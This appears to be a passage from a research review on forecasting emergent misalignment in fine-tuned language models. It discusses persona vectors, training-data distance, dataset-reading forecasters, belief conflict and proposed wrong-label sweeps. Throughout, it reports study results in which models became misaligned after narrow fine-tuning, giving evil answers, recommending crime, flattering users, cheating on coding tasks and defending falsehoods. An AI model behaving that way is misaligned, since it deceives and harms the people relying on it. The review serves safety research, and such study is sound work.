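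Goodfire is building the method into a product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The bigger problem for our purposes is that the behaviours in its examples are mostly present in the training data already. In one example, the preferred responses comply with fictional framings, and the model learns to do the same. In another, the model learned to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions, while its general level of flattery stayed about the same. A method could forecast narrow lessons like these very well and still be unable to forecast emergent misalignment, where training on bad medical advice, for example, can lead a model to recommend bank robbery.

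Bhalla and colleagues also steered a model during training, using a method similar to one from *Persona Vectors*. They planted traits such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a direction for each trait from separate data. When they steered the model towards a trait during preference training, the trained model showed substantially less of it. This is probably because steering already made the trait-heavy responses likely, so learning the trait would have lowered the training loss by less. The result suggests that a direction chosen in advance can causally affect what a model learns, but it doesn't show how much of the trait an unsteered model would learn.

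### Choosing the measurement after seeing the outcome

Testing a latent on the same models that researchers used to choose it is circular, and having so many latents to choose from makes this worse. If the changes in GPT-4o's 2.1 million latents were pure noise and we compared nine misaligned models with nine aligned ones, each latent would have a 1 in 48,620 chance of rising more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. About 43 latents would therefore separate the two groups perfectly by chance, and they wouldn't help classify a nineteenth model.

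The toxic persona latent is not a fluke of this kind, because Wang and colleagues also required it to change behaviour under steering, and Vetter and colleagues found that steering random latents almost never causes misalignment. But its record probably still overstates how well it predicts misalignment. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents on models trained on obviously wrong answers, so the models trained on subtly wrong answers are a partial test, but GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers to the same users' questions. The model that learned to cheat on coding tasks is a more independent test, but it is only one model.

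Vetter and colleagues ran another partial test by training Gemma 2 on question-answer pairs inspired by documents that activated a latent in Gemma 3. After this training, 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 7.1% when the pairs were based on its own latent. Content selected using one model's latent therefore produced misaligned answers in a different model.

Persona vectors mostly avoid this circularity, because researchers can build them from prompts without training a misaligned model. But with eight traits and 40 layers, a researcher has 320 scores to choose from, and reporting only the trait that worked best would make the test circular again.

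### What a clean test needs

Before any fine-tuning, the forecaster should fix the trait, the direction, the layer, the steering strength and the formula that turns a score into a prediction. The test datasets should cover new subjects and come from a different author, in case the score reflects one language model's style of writing bad advice. They should also vary widely in how much misalignment they cause, and include some that cause none.

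The models should be new as well. In their *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark, Chen and colleagues fit a forecaster on 12 weaker models and test it on the five most capable ones, using datasets that are also new to it. Only about 22% of the test cases show a failure, so always predicting no failure would be right about 78% of the time. They therefore also report AUROC and accuracy on a balanced set of cases.

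A persona score also has to beat simpler predictors. Beating the untouched model's rate of misaligned choices would prove little, because that rate has an AUROC of 0.410 on this benchmark, which is worse than guessing. For mixtures, a harder baseline is the share of wrong answers in the data, and for datasets like those in *Knowingly Wrong*, it is a judge's rating of how wrong the answers are.

Chen and colleagues also found that outcomes vary more with the dataset than with the model or failure mode. A persona score could therefore do well overall by ranking datasets correctly, even if it didn't show which models are more susceptible. To detect this, the experimenter should report the correlation across datasets within each model separately from the correlation across models for each dataset.

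The sample size for each correlation is the number of datasets or models, not the number of questions each model answers. With 12 datasets, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. The matched experiment has eight strong models, so a correlation across them would have to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and a moderately good forecast could easily go undetected.

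## Do data similarity and data reading forecast emergent misalignment better?

Some methods forecast emergent misalignment without using personas. One measures how close a test question is to the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning, and it predicts fairly well which questions will draw harmful answers. Another has a language model read the training data, and it predicts fairly well which datasets will cause harm. But neither is much help in predicting which models will generalize further from the same data, and nobody appears to have tried either on weak labels.

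### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their test questions were 822 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. To find prompts that leave room for harm, they told a small model to be evil and kept the prompts to which it gave an evil answer. They then computed each prompt's distance from the training data in the untouched model:

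$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\left(h(x), \bar{h}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$, and $\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$ is the average of $h(x)$ over the training prompts.

A judge scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. The mean rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more evil answers. In the same models without the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the prompts alone don't explain it.

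The forecast is much weaker for a single prompt than for a group of 20, because averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the scatter. If the scatter is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts is enough to produce the −0.73 across groups. Distance would then explain only about 5% of the variation between prompts.

Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could only identify after seeing the outcomes. The correlation is negative at many layers, so the pattern is probably real, but choosing a layer beforehand would usually give a weaker correlation. Using straight-line distance instead of the angle also changed the correlation's sign for Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, because straight-line distance in that model mostly reflects the length of the activations.

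A bigger limitation is that distance can forecast which prompts the harm will reach but not how much harm a dataset will cause. In the matched experiment, the correct arm and the harmful arm use the same questions. $\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$ depends only on the questions, so every test prompt would have the same distance in both arms. To tell the arms apart, the experimenter would have to include the answers in the average.

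### Why some questions are more vulnerable

A prompt's distance from the training data may partly reflect how open-ended the prompt is. A request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, a judge model rated the prompts closest to the training data as the most open-ended. Li and colleagues found no similarly strong relationship for insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

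Other work also suggests that some prompts are inherently vulnerable. Askin and colleagues had a judge model rate how much opportunity each prompt gives for a coherent harmful answer, without showing the judge any answers. Prompts with higher ratings tended to draw more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that activations on the test prompts alone can predict the later alignment scores. This works with activations from either the pre-trained model or the chat model, so at least some of the relevant information is present before chat training. A fair test of distance should therefore check whether it adds predictive power to a simple rating of the prompt.

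Distance also fails to forecast how evil scores change when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, 200 times each. The evil scores had an average spread of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model, but their correlation with distance was never stronger than −0.12. A direction that the researchers fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores on the 822 prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting it requires a model that is already misaligned, so it can only forecast how that model will respond to new wordings.

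Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the persona explanation. They reason that if fine-tuning simply gave the model an evil persona, an evil system prompt should produce the same pattern. On four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and only −0.08 with the evil prompt. But the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. So prompting and fine-tuning do have different effects, at least in some models, but a weaker version of the persona explanation could still be true: fine-tuning may make the bad persona more likely to appear on prompts that resemble the training data.

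### Do misaligned models share a direction?

A general misalignment direction would make forecasting easier, because the same direction could work for every dataset. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that such a direction exists. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo's team extracted directions from models trained on different harmful datasets and found that the cosine similarities between them were mostly above 0.8.

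Li and colleagues suspected that the datasets gave similar directions because they had similar formats. They rewrote bad advice as code without changing its content. For example, one original answer claims that a new exercise routine disqualifies someone from donating blood for six months. In the code version, the user asks the model to complete a function that checks whether a person can donate, and the model writes the same false rule into it. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. The code format caused less misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

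The format also changed the direction. In a Qwen model, the directions for bad medical advice and for unpopular tastes in music and art had a cosine similarity of 0.80, although the subjects have little in common. The direction for bad medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction for the same advice written as code, and −0.12 with the direction for the unpopular tastes written as code.

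Li and colleagues also tested whether removing a direction reduces misalignment. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is hard to reconcile with a single shared direction. Their account doesn't fully explain it either, because the two directions are almost perpendicular, and removing an unrelated direction should have little effect. Perhaps removing the code direction also removes something that restrains the medical model. The result comes from one model, so it's worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

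Other evidence supports convergence. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* compares changes in weights instead of activations. It finds that different narrow tasks change the weights in similar directions, and that blends of the resulting models remain harmful. These findings may be compatible with Li and colleagues', since similar weight changes can shift activations differently on different prompts.

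The dispute matters for the matched experiment mainly because all the arms use one format, which alone could make the directions for weak labels and harmful answers look similar. To remove the shared format's contribution, the experimenter should subtract the correct arm's average activations from those of each other arm before comparing directions. If the weak-label and harmful directions still lie along one line, that would support the same-feature reading.

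### Adding the training data to the model

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues forecast the effects of fine-tuning by steering the original model with the average activation from the training data. Their worst forecast was for New York City, where they predicted a rise but fine-tuning cut the rate from 75.8% to 3.4%.

The control data help explain this wrong forecast. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no hidden preference for New York, cut the rate even further, to 0.8%. So the New York data seem to have raised the preference slightly compared with ordinary data, as the method forecast, but fine-tuning in general sharply reduced it. A forecast of the difference between the two datasets might have got the direction right.

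If the average activation captures what a dataset teaches, subtracting it should have roughly the opposite effect to adding it. For the instruction dataset with safety topics, adding twice the average raised unsafe answers from 40.8% to 47.3%, but subtracting the same amount also raised them, to 48.0%. The increase may therefore have come from disturbing the model, not from anything specific to the data. For the dataset without safety topics, adding the average raised the rate and subtracting it left the rate almost unchanged, which is closer to the expected pattern.

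The method also ignores the amount of training data. In the Reagan experiment, doubling the average over four examples gave a forecast of 17.6%, and so did doubling the average over 256. Using only a few examples takes little compute, but an average doesn't measure how far thousands of training examples will push the model, which in this case reached 98.4%.

### Reading the data

Chen and colleagues built the largest test of forecasting so far, with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and flattery. Each dataset has 1,000 examples. Ten datasets contain subtle examples of one failure, six contain harmless questions and answers, and the rest are samples of real training data, most of them with bad examples mixed in. To measure a failure mode, the researchers ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sample 20 answers per question.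 The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will make that failure meaningfully more common.

Their best forecaster combines four numbers, all available before fine-tuning:

- $\alpha$ is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs.
- $\gamma$ is how coherently the data push towards this failure. GPT-5 reads a sample of the data and writes a short report, and a second model scores the report for each failure mode.
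- $B$ is the dataset's highest $\gamma$ across all failure modes.
- $b$ is how often the untouched model already picks the misaligned option.

A logistic regression turns them into a probability. With each number in standard deviations from its average, the fit is:

$$p = \sigma\left(-1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha + 2.40\,B - 0.50\,\gamma - 0.19\,b\right)$$

For an average case, the forecast is 12%. $B$ and $\gamma$ nearly always rise together, and if both are one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48%. A similar increase in $b$ lowers it only from 12% to 10%.

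On new models and new datasets, this forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801. Leading language models did much worse when asked for a probability directly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Showing them the results of training weaker models on the same data raised their AUROCs to between 0.72 and 0.76.

Much of the 0.801 AUROC comes from some failures being more common than others. $\alpha$ alone gives 0.713, although it doesn't distinguish between datasets. Adding $b$ raises the AUROC to 0.736, and reading the data adds about another 0.07.

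By itself, $b$ has an AUROC of only 0.410. An AUROC below 0.5 means that cases with a higher starting rate were less likely to count as failures after training. Chen and colleagues think this is largely arithmetic, because they define a failure as a rise from the starting rate. They call $b$ a "probe", but it records which answers the model picks and doesn't use the model's activations, as a linear probe would. So we can't tell from its poor result whether a linear probe or a persona vector would forecast better.

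A low rate of misalignment before fine-tuning doesn't seem to protect a model either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pre-training data differed in their content about AI. Some were much less misaligned than others before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned when fine-tuned on each of three harmful datasets, and their answers were comparably extreme.

The benchmark also shows how much salience could still explain. In the training cases, the dataset accounts for 33% of the variance in outcomes, the model for 19%, and the failure mode for 8%. The remaining 40% is noise and effects specific to combinations of model and dataset. Three of the forecaster's four numbers are the same for every model, so for a given dataset and failure mode, only $b$ can distinguish between models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous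 a dataset is. If some models turn bad more readily because a bad character is more salient in them, a salience measurement should improve on this forecaster where it is weakest, in distinguishing between models.

The headline figure warrants some caution. The 426 test cases come from only 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets, so they are far from independent. Repeating the test with other random splits gave AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.90. The outcomes are also multiple-choice answers, not free text. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the multiple-choice results improved slightly, but the benefit in long conversations was unclear.

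Reading the data can also miss hidden preferences. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their datasets that contained such preferences, and it detected nothing in any of them. Their own method at least got the direction right for pandas and Reagan. Reading the text and measuring activations could therefore complement each other.

Both kinds of forecast also depend on what we count as misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tests eight models on 13 datasets and finds that fine-tuned models with the same score on a standard set of eight questions can misbehave in different ways. A forecast could therefore predict the overall rate of misbehaviour correctly but be wrong about the kind. Forecasting each failure mode separately, as Chen and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

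### Overlapping features and well-learned tasks

Two further accounts suggest what a measurement of the model could look for. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by the geometry of superposition, which is the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. If training moves activations a distance $s$ along a direction $u$, they also move along any other feature's direction $v$:

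$$\text{movement along } v = s \cos(u, v)$$

If the directions for "bad medical advice" and "malicious character" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, strengthening the first by 10 units strengthens the second by 3. On this account, the overlap in the model before fine-tuning should predict how far harm spreads. This account requires only that the two directions overlap, not that the model adopts a persona.

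Askin and colleagues came closer to testing salience. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks that each have two valid answers. In one task, the model sees a sequence of steps and can repeat either the last or the first. They labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", taught the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one setting. The better the model had learned a task before this fine-tuning, the further the misaligned answers spread to other settings. A measurement taken before the harmful training therefore tracked its effect, although there were only six tasks.

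They also varied how often the misaligned answers appeared in pre-training. For the hardest task, raising their share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other settings, from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. More exposure to a behaviour might make it easier to bring out, but only when the model hasn't already learned the task well. These "misaligned" answers are harmless patterns, so the results are about how the effects of training spread rather than about harm in particular.

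### What each method would predict for weak labels

Distance from the training data would forecast which questions weak-label training affects, but not whether the answers improve. On questions close to the training data, the strong model could be applying what it knows or copying the supervisor's mistakes. Since the matched experiment has correct answers, the experimenter could compute one average over the questions the supervisor got right and another over those it got wrong. Answers should improve more on test questions closer to the first average. If the supervisor's errors are random, the two averages will be nearly the same, and the gains should be spread more evenly.

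If weak-to-strong generalization has a convergent direction, different weak supervisors should move the strong model's activations in the same direction, even when they make different mistakes. Li and colleagues' results suggest this would hold only for supervisors that label data in the same format.

The average-activation method would probably make the same forecast for the weak-label and random-error arms. Both have the same share of correct answers, and averaging discards the information about which answer belongs to which question. But Burns and colleagues found that students gain much more when the errors are random, so the method would miss one of the clearest effects in weak-to-strong training.

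Under the superposition account, the relevant overlap is between the strong model's directions for truth and for the supervisor's choices. An experimenter could measure it by training two linear probes on the strong model before fine-tuning, one on the correct labels and one on the weak labels, and comparing their directions. With the same supervisor, strong models whose two directions are closer should gain more from the weak labels. If the truth direction also points away from the bad character, weak labels that strengthen truth should make the model slightly less misaligned.

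Askin and colleagues' results suggest that gains from weak labels should spread further on tasks the strong model already does well. If accuracy, like misalignment, depends more on the task than on the subject, training on medical questions should help more with chemistry questions in the same format than with summaries of medical texts.

An auditor that reads the weak labels could estimate how many are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern. But it would give the same forecast for every strong model, although PGR on language tasks rises with the strong model's size. The forecast therefore needs a term for the strong model. In the logistic regression, the experimenter could replace $b$ with a truth probe's score when forecasting PGR, and with the steering slope for a bad character when forecasting misalignment. If salience matters, both replacements should improve the forecasts for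 new models, even when the forecasts already account for how hazardous or accurate the training data are.

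## What happens when a model is trained on answers it believes are false?

A model trained on answers it believes are false learns to give such answers, and it can also become misaligned on unrelated questions. *Knowingly Wrong* finds more misalignment when the model disbelieved the answers more strongly beforehand. This is the closest existing link between emergent misalignment and weak-to-strong generalization, because its training answers, like many weak labels, are false but harmless. It also raises a puzzle. Knowing the truth should help a strong model overcome its supervisor's mistakes, but here it goes with more misalignment. ("Belief" is shorthand for what a model's answer probabilities or a truth probe favour.)

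### Five levels of wrongness

The researchers generated the five levels of wrong answers with Qwen3.6-27B, the model they were going to train. They had it give wrong answers to questions in four subjects, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a smaller Qwen model produced "Madrid" at level 1, "London" at level 3, and a tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico at level 5. It isn't clear why London is more wrong than Madrid, so the levels are probably rough. In mathematics, level 1 is mostly sound working that ends in the wrong number, such as 110 instead of 108.

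Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured the model's beliefs on held-out questions. They gave it multiple-choice questions with the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, and rotated the options so that position couldn't affect the result. They also used a truth probe. By both measures, answers that were more wrong were easier for the model to tell from the truth.

In all four subjects, the less probability the original model had given to a level's answers compared with the true answer, the more misaligned the copy fine-tuned on those answers became. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 on Betley's questions and stronger than 0.7 on a set from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The fine-tuned models kept most of their general knowledge, so they weren't simply broken.

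With only five levels per subject, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so the agreement between four subjects is more convincing than any single correlation. A bigger problem is that the more absurd an answer is, the more it contradicts the model's beliefs and the more it looks like mockery or sabotage. This experiment can't show which of these matters.

### One false fact, told in two ways

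Developers are unlikely to train a model on thousands of absurd answers, but they do update facts, so the researchers changed one fact at a time. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 for which the original model clearly preferred the true version.

The researchers built three datasets for each fact. For Brexit, the questions include requests to explain the 2016 referendum and to plan a weekend in Paris for someone living in London. One dataset contains truthful answers. For the "instructed-false" dataset, the researchers told a model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the "immersive-false" dataset, they described a world where the false version was true and what followed from it, and told the model that it knew this was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

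After fine-tuning, they used a truth probe to measure how much of the original belief survived:

$$B = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

A large $B$ means that the model still represents the true version as true, although it now asserts the false one. Across the instructed-false models, $B$ correlated with misaligned answers at 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on AISI's. The exception was Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its $B$ would predict. The 0.96 figure appears to exclude Pluto.

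The immersive-false version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. For the remaining fact, about mitochondria, the versions tied on AISI's questions, but the immersive-false version caused less misalignment on Betley's. Most of the immersive-false models had a negative $B$, so they had come to represent the false version of the fact as truer.

This fits the idea that a coherent story lets the model believe what it says. But the two sets of answers came from models with different instructions, one of which was to deceive, and those instructions could have left traces in the text. A classifier that counted words told the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact left out of its training. So there is little wording shared across facts that could explain the result, though subtler traces are possible. Having a third model paraphrase both datasets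 would help check for them.

### Which measurements came before training?

The correlation of 0.96 is the most striking number, but it isn't a forecast.

| Measurement | When | What it tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong answers | Before | Misalignment across the five levels, within each subject |
| Projection of the data onto persona vectors | Before | Wrongness within each subject, but not which framing of a fact does more harm |
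| Content filters | Before | Neither false dataset: they flagged almost nothing |
| Surviving belief, $B$ | After | Misalignment across facts |
| Shift of the model along persona vectors | After | Wrongness of the training answers |

The model's belief in a fact before fine-tuning is the same whichever dataset it is then fine-tuned on, so that belief alone can't predict the difference between the two framings. A prediction would also have to use the text of the answers.

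Persona projections do use the text, but they didn't rank the two framings. The researchers projected the data for seven facts onto eight persona vectors. The two false datasets scored similarly on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, and both scored higher than the true ones. When the facts were compared one by one, only sycophancy was reliably higher in the instructed-false data than in the other false dataset, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that this reflects their instruction to assert the claim without qualification. If anything, the scores for evil and callousness went in the opposite direction from the one expected.

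Comparisons between subjects are also difficult. Within a subject, the projection onto dishonesty usually rose with wrongness (median rank correlation 0.80), but across all 20 datasets its correlation with misalignment was only 0.05. The projection onto Machiavellianism had a correlation of 0.78 with misalignment, but to use it as a predictor, someone would have had to pick it from eight traits before seeing the results.

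The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning with a small add-on, and only on Qwen and Gemma models. They haven't tested facts from after a model's knowledge cutoff, or models that reason before answering. Two other gaps matter for weak-to-strong generalization: the wrongness experiment varies how wrong each answer is but keeps the share of wrong answers at 100%, and no weak supervisor determines which answers are wrong.

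### Belief conflict as a rival explanation

*Knowingly Wrong* attributes the misalignment to a conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true. This "belief conflict" explanation competes with the salience hypothesis because it does not depend on how strongly the model represents a harmful character.

But the persona account can also explain why belief matters. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid is lying only if they know it isn't. A dishonest character therefore fits the training answers only if the model can tell that they are false. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could compare models that know a subject equally well but differ in how easily steering makes them dishonest. The salience hypothesis predicts that the more steerable models will become more misaligned, while belief conflict alone predicts no difference.

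The evidence for belief conflict is also less consistent than a correlation of 0.96 suggests, because the truth probe's relationship to misalignment reverses between the two experiments. In the single-fact experiment, the most misaligned models are those whose probes still separate true from false most clearly. In the wrongness experiment, the models trained on the most wrong answers are the most misaligned, but their probes separate those answers from the truth less clearly. The researchers still see a conflict there because the models prefer the true answer in multiple choice. They may be right, but a theory that counts either probe result as inconsistency is hard to refute. A new test should specify in advance which two measurements have to disagree.

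*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides evidence that misaligned models change what they represent as true. Truth-probe scores were scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After training that made Llama 3.3 70B emergently misaligned, scores for falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, while scores for neutral falsehoods barely changed. When challenged, the misaligned model defended 56% of its false statements across all categories, while the original model defended almost none. When a model was instead trained to speak as a historical figure such as Darwin, scores for the figure's outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time.

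These results don't refute the belief-conflict explanation, because the model wasn't trained on the atrocity claims. A conflict over medical facts could come first, followed by a broader change in worldview. The role-playing models are a better test because they assert claims that they still represent as false. If asserting such claims is enough to cause misalignment, these models should be misaligned too, unless the prompt prevents this by presenting the claims as part of a role.

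Sturgeon and colleagues also found that this training rotates the truth direction, leaving it with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the original. Researchers measuring whether a model's beliefs survive the training should therefore report results from both the original probe and one retrained on the fine-tuned model.

### When knowing the truth helps and when it harms

The share of wrong answers could explain much of the puzzle. Suppose that each question has one correct and one wrong candidate answer, and that a share $p$ of the training labels, chosen at random, is wrong. Knowing the truth then tells the model this much about each label, in bits:

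$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With two equally likely answers, knowing the true one gives 1 bit of information about the label when every label is correct, 0.19 bits when a quarter are wrong, and 0 when half are. The information then rises again, to 0.19 bits when three quarters are wrong and 1 bit when all are. When most labels are correct, a model can use its knowledge to give the true answer, and it becomes more accurate than its labels. When most are wrong, it can use the same knowledge to avoid the true answer, which looks much like lying. Salient knowledge of the truth could therefore lead to weak-to-strong generalization in the first case and misalignment in the second. Free-text answers can be wrong in many ways, so no single wrong answer is as common as the correct one until well over half the labels are wrong.

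Belief conflict suggests a different quantity, which takes in the share, plausibility and pattern of the errors together. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the untouched model gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, an experimenter can compute

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(y_n^{\text{true}} \mid x_n)}{q(y_n^{\text{train}} \mid x_n)}$$

before any training. Correct labels add nothing to $C$. An error adds about 4.2 bits if the model gives 90% to the true answer and 5% to the wrong one, but only 0.3 bits if it gives them 50% and 40%. If 36% of the labels are wrong, $C$ is about 1.5 when all the errors are of the confident kind and 0.12 when all are of the uncertain kind.

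A weak supervisor probably makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where the strong model is also less sure, so its labels may conflict with the strong model's beliefs much less than random errors at the same rate would. Burns and colleagues built labels that would help test this. They kept the error rate fixed and flipped labels either on the questions where a strong model trained on correct answers was least confident or on those where it was most confidently correct, but they didn't measure misalignment.

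The pattern of errors also affects accuracy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that making 20% of a small classifier's training labels wrong lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points when the errors were random, but by 7.4 points when they confused similar categories. This is a different kind of model, but the result is consistent with the theory that students copy errors they can easily represent. A student trained on random errors might therefore recover the truth better than one trained on a supervisor's errors, but also become more misaligned.

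The plausibility of the false answers should matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *Knowingly Wrong* found more misalignment when the errors were more blatant, while Wang and colleagues found slightly less when the errors in their advice data were more blatant. Harm may explain the difference. A subtle error in medical advice can be more dangerous than a blatant one because someone might follow it, whereas a subtle error in arithmetic is usually just a slip.

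### What existing sweeps show

The closest experiment to a sweep over the share of wrong answers comes from Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time, with 10% to 90% wrong answers, and tested both competence in the subject and misalignment outside it. These are their results for finance, with the shares of acceptable answers calculated from the published counts:

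| Wrong training answers | Acceptable finance answers (obvious errors / subtle errors) | Evil answers to other questions (obvious errors / subtle errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 25% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 50% | 90% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 75% | 42% / 94% | 9.5% / 5.0% |
| 90% | 15% / 33% | 22.5% / 38.9% |

When half the training answers were wrong, the model still gave acceptable answers at least 90% of the time and showed no misalignment. When 90% were wrong, it answered poorly and showed misalignment. This roughly fits the idea that knowing the truth helps until wrong answers dominate. But GPT-4o already gave acceptable answers to 97% of the finance questions before this training, so the model mostly kept an ability it already had. The wrong answers also didn't come from a weak supervisor.

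The study's misalignment table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, and its text contradicts itself about whether training data with 10% to 25% wrong answers does much damage. The study compares its models with GPT-4o before fine-tuning and doesn't include one trained entirely on correct answers. Bad financial advice can also be harmful, so these results can't separate the effect of training on false answers from the effect of training on harmful ones.

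Ordinary test questions may also miss misalignment, so a rate of 0% doesn't rule it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat data. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

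They found a similar effect with recipes. This result is more relevant to weak labels because the good and bad examples had the same format. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe. GPT-4o trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. If a weak supervisor's mistakes cluster in one topic, misalignment might appear only when a question touches on that topic.

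### A sweep from 0% to 100% wrong labels

The matched experiment could test these ideas by training models on datasets with 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% wrong labels. The main sweep should use only the wrong but harmless answers, so that harm doesn't rise with the share of wrong labels. A second version could use absurd but harmless answers, to vary plausibility.

At each share of wrong answers between 0% and 100%, the experimenter would compare placing the errors at random with placing them on the questions the weak supervisor is most likely to miss. At 25% and 50%, a third pattern would place them on the questions where the strong model, before this training, is most confident of the correct answer. If absurd answers are tested only in the random pattern, there are 20 conditions. Three runs of each would make 60 runs per model, and two or three models would be enough for a start.

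Every trained model would take the same tests. Truth recovery is accuracy on new questions minus the share of training labels that are correct. PGR would also be reported wherever the gap to the ceiling is large enough. The misaligned-answer rate would be measured on both the standard questions and versions that resemble the training data, including any topic where the errors cluster. Models saved partway through training would be tested too. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that early in reinforcement learning, correct answers can become more likely even on mislabelled questions. If something similar happens in fine-tuning, a test at the end could miss it.

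The hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Truth recovery | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rule (salience) | Lasts to higher shares of wrong labels in models where truth is more salient | Start at lower shares in models where a dishonest character is more salient |
| Shared feature (honest, competent answering) | Lasts longest in models where this feature is most salient | Start latest in those same models |
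| Belief conflict | Makes no separate prediction | Rise with $C$, so the best-informed models become the most misaligned |

The predictions of the shared-feature and belief-conflict hypotheses differ most clearly for well-informed models. If one feature supports both truth and good conduct, the models that stay truthful longest during training should also take longest to become misaligned. If conflict between labels and beliefs causes misalignment, those models should be the most vulnerable at any given share of wrong labels. In that case, putting the wrong labels on the questions a model is surest about should also make it more misaligned, even if the share of wrong labels stays the same.

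The two accounts also predict different relationships between misalignment and the share of wrong labels. Correct labels add nothing to $C$, so with random errors $C$ rises linearly with that share, and the simplest version of belief conflict predicts a gradual rise in misalignment. On the persona account, correct labels are evidence against a dishonest character, so there should be a threshold. Suppose an honest but fallible adviser answers correctly 80% of the time, makes a plausible mistake 19.9% of the time and says something absurd 0.1% of the time, while a liar gives these three kinds of answer 10%, 45% and 45% of the time. The liar then becomes the better explanation of the training data once 72% of the answers are plausible mistakes, or once 25% are absurd, with the rest correct. These numbers are invented, but the persona account predicts that absurd errors will lower the threshold.

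The zeros in the finance results look more like a threshold than a gradual rise, as do Wang and colleagues' results for mixed data. But a judge that counts only extreme answers can make a gradual change look like a threshold, so the experimenter should also report the average alignment score.

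## Do the forecasts hold across model sizes and pretraining stages?

Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment both often increase with model size, although there are exceptions for each. Many other properties of a model also grow with size, so a useless measurement could seem to predict both outcomes. Comparing models of the same size reduces this problem. Comparing checkpoints of one model, which are copies saved during pretraining, reduces it further because the architecture and size stay the same. One study has tracked weak-to-strong generalization through pretraining and another has tracked persona vectors, but they used different models.

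### Weak labels and the size of the student

Burns and colleagues used models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pre-training data, with pre-training compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. As the strong model grew, PGR rose on language tasks, fell on chess puzzles, and stayed near 10% on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. These results are from 2023, and outsiders can't repeat them exactly because OpenAI has not released the models.

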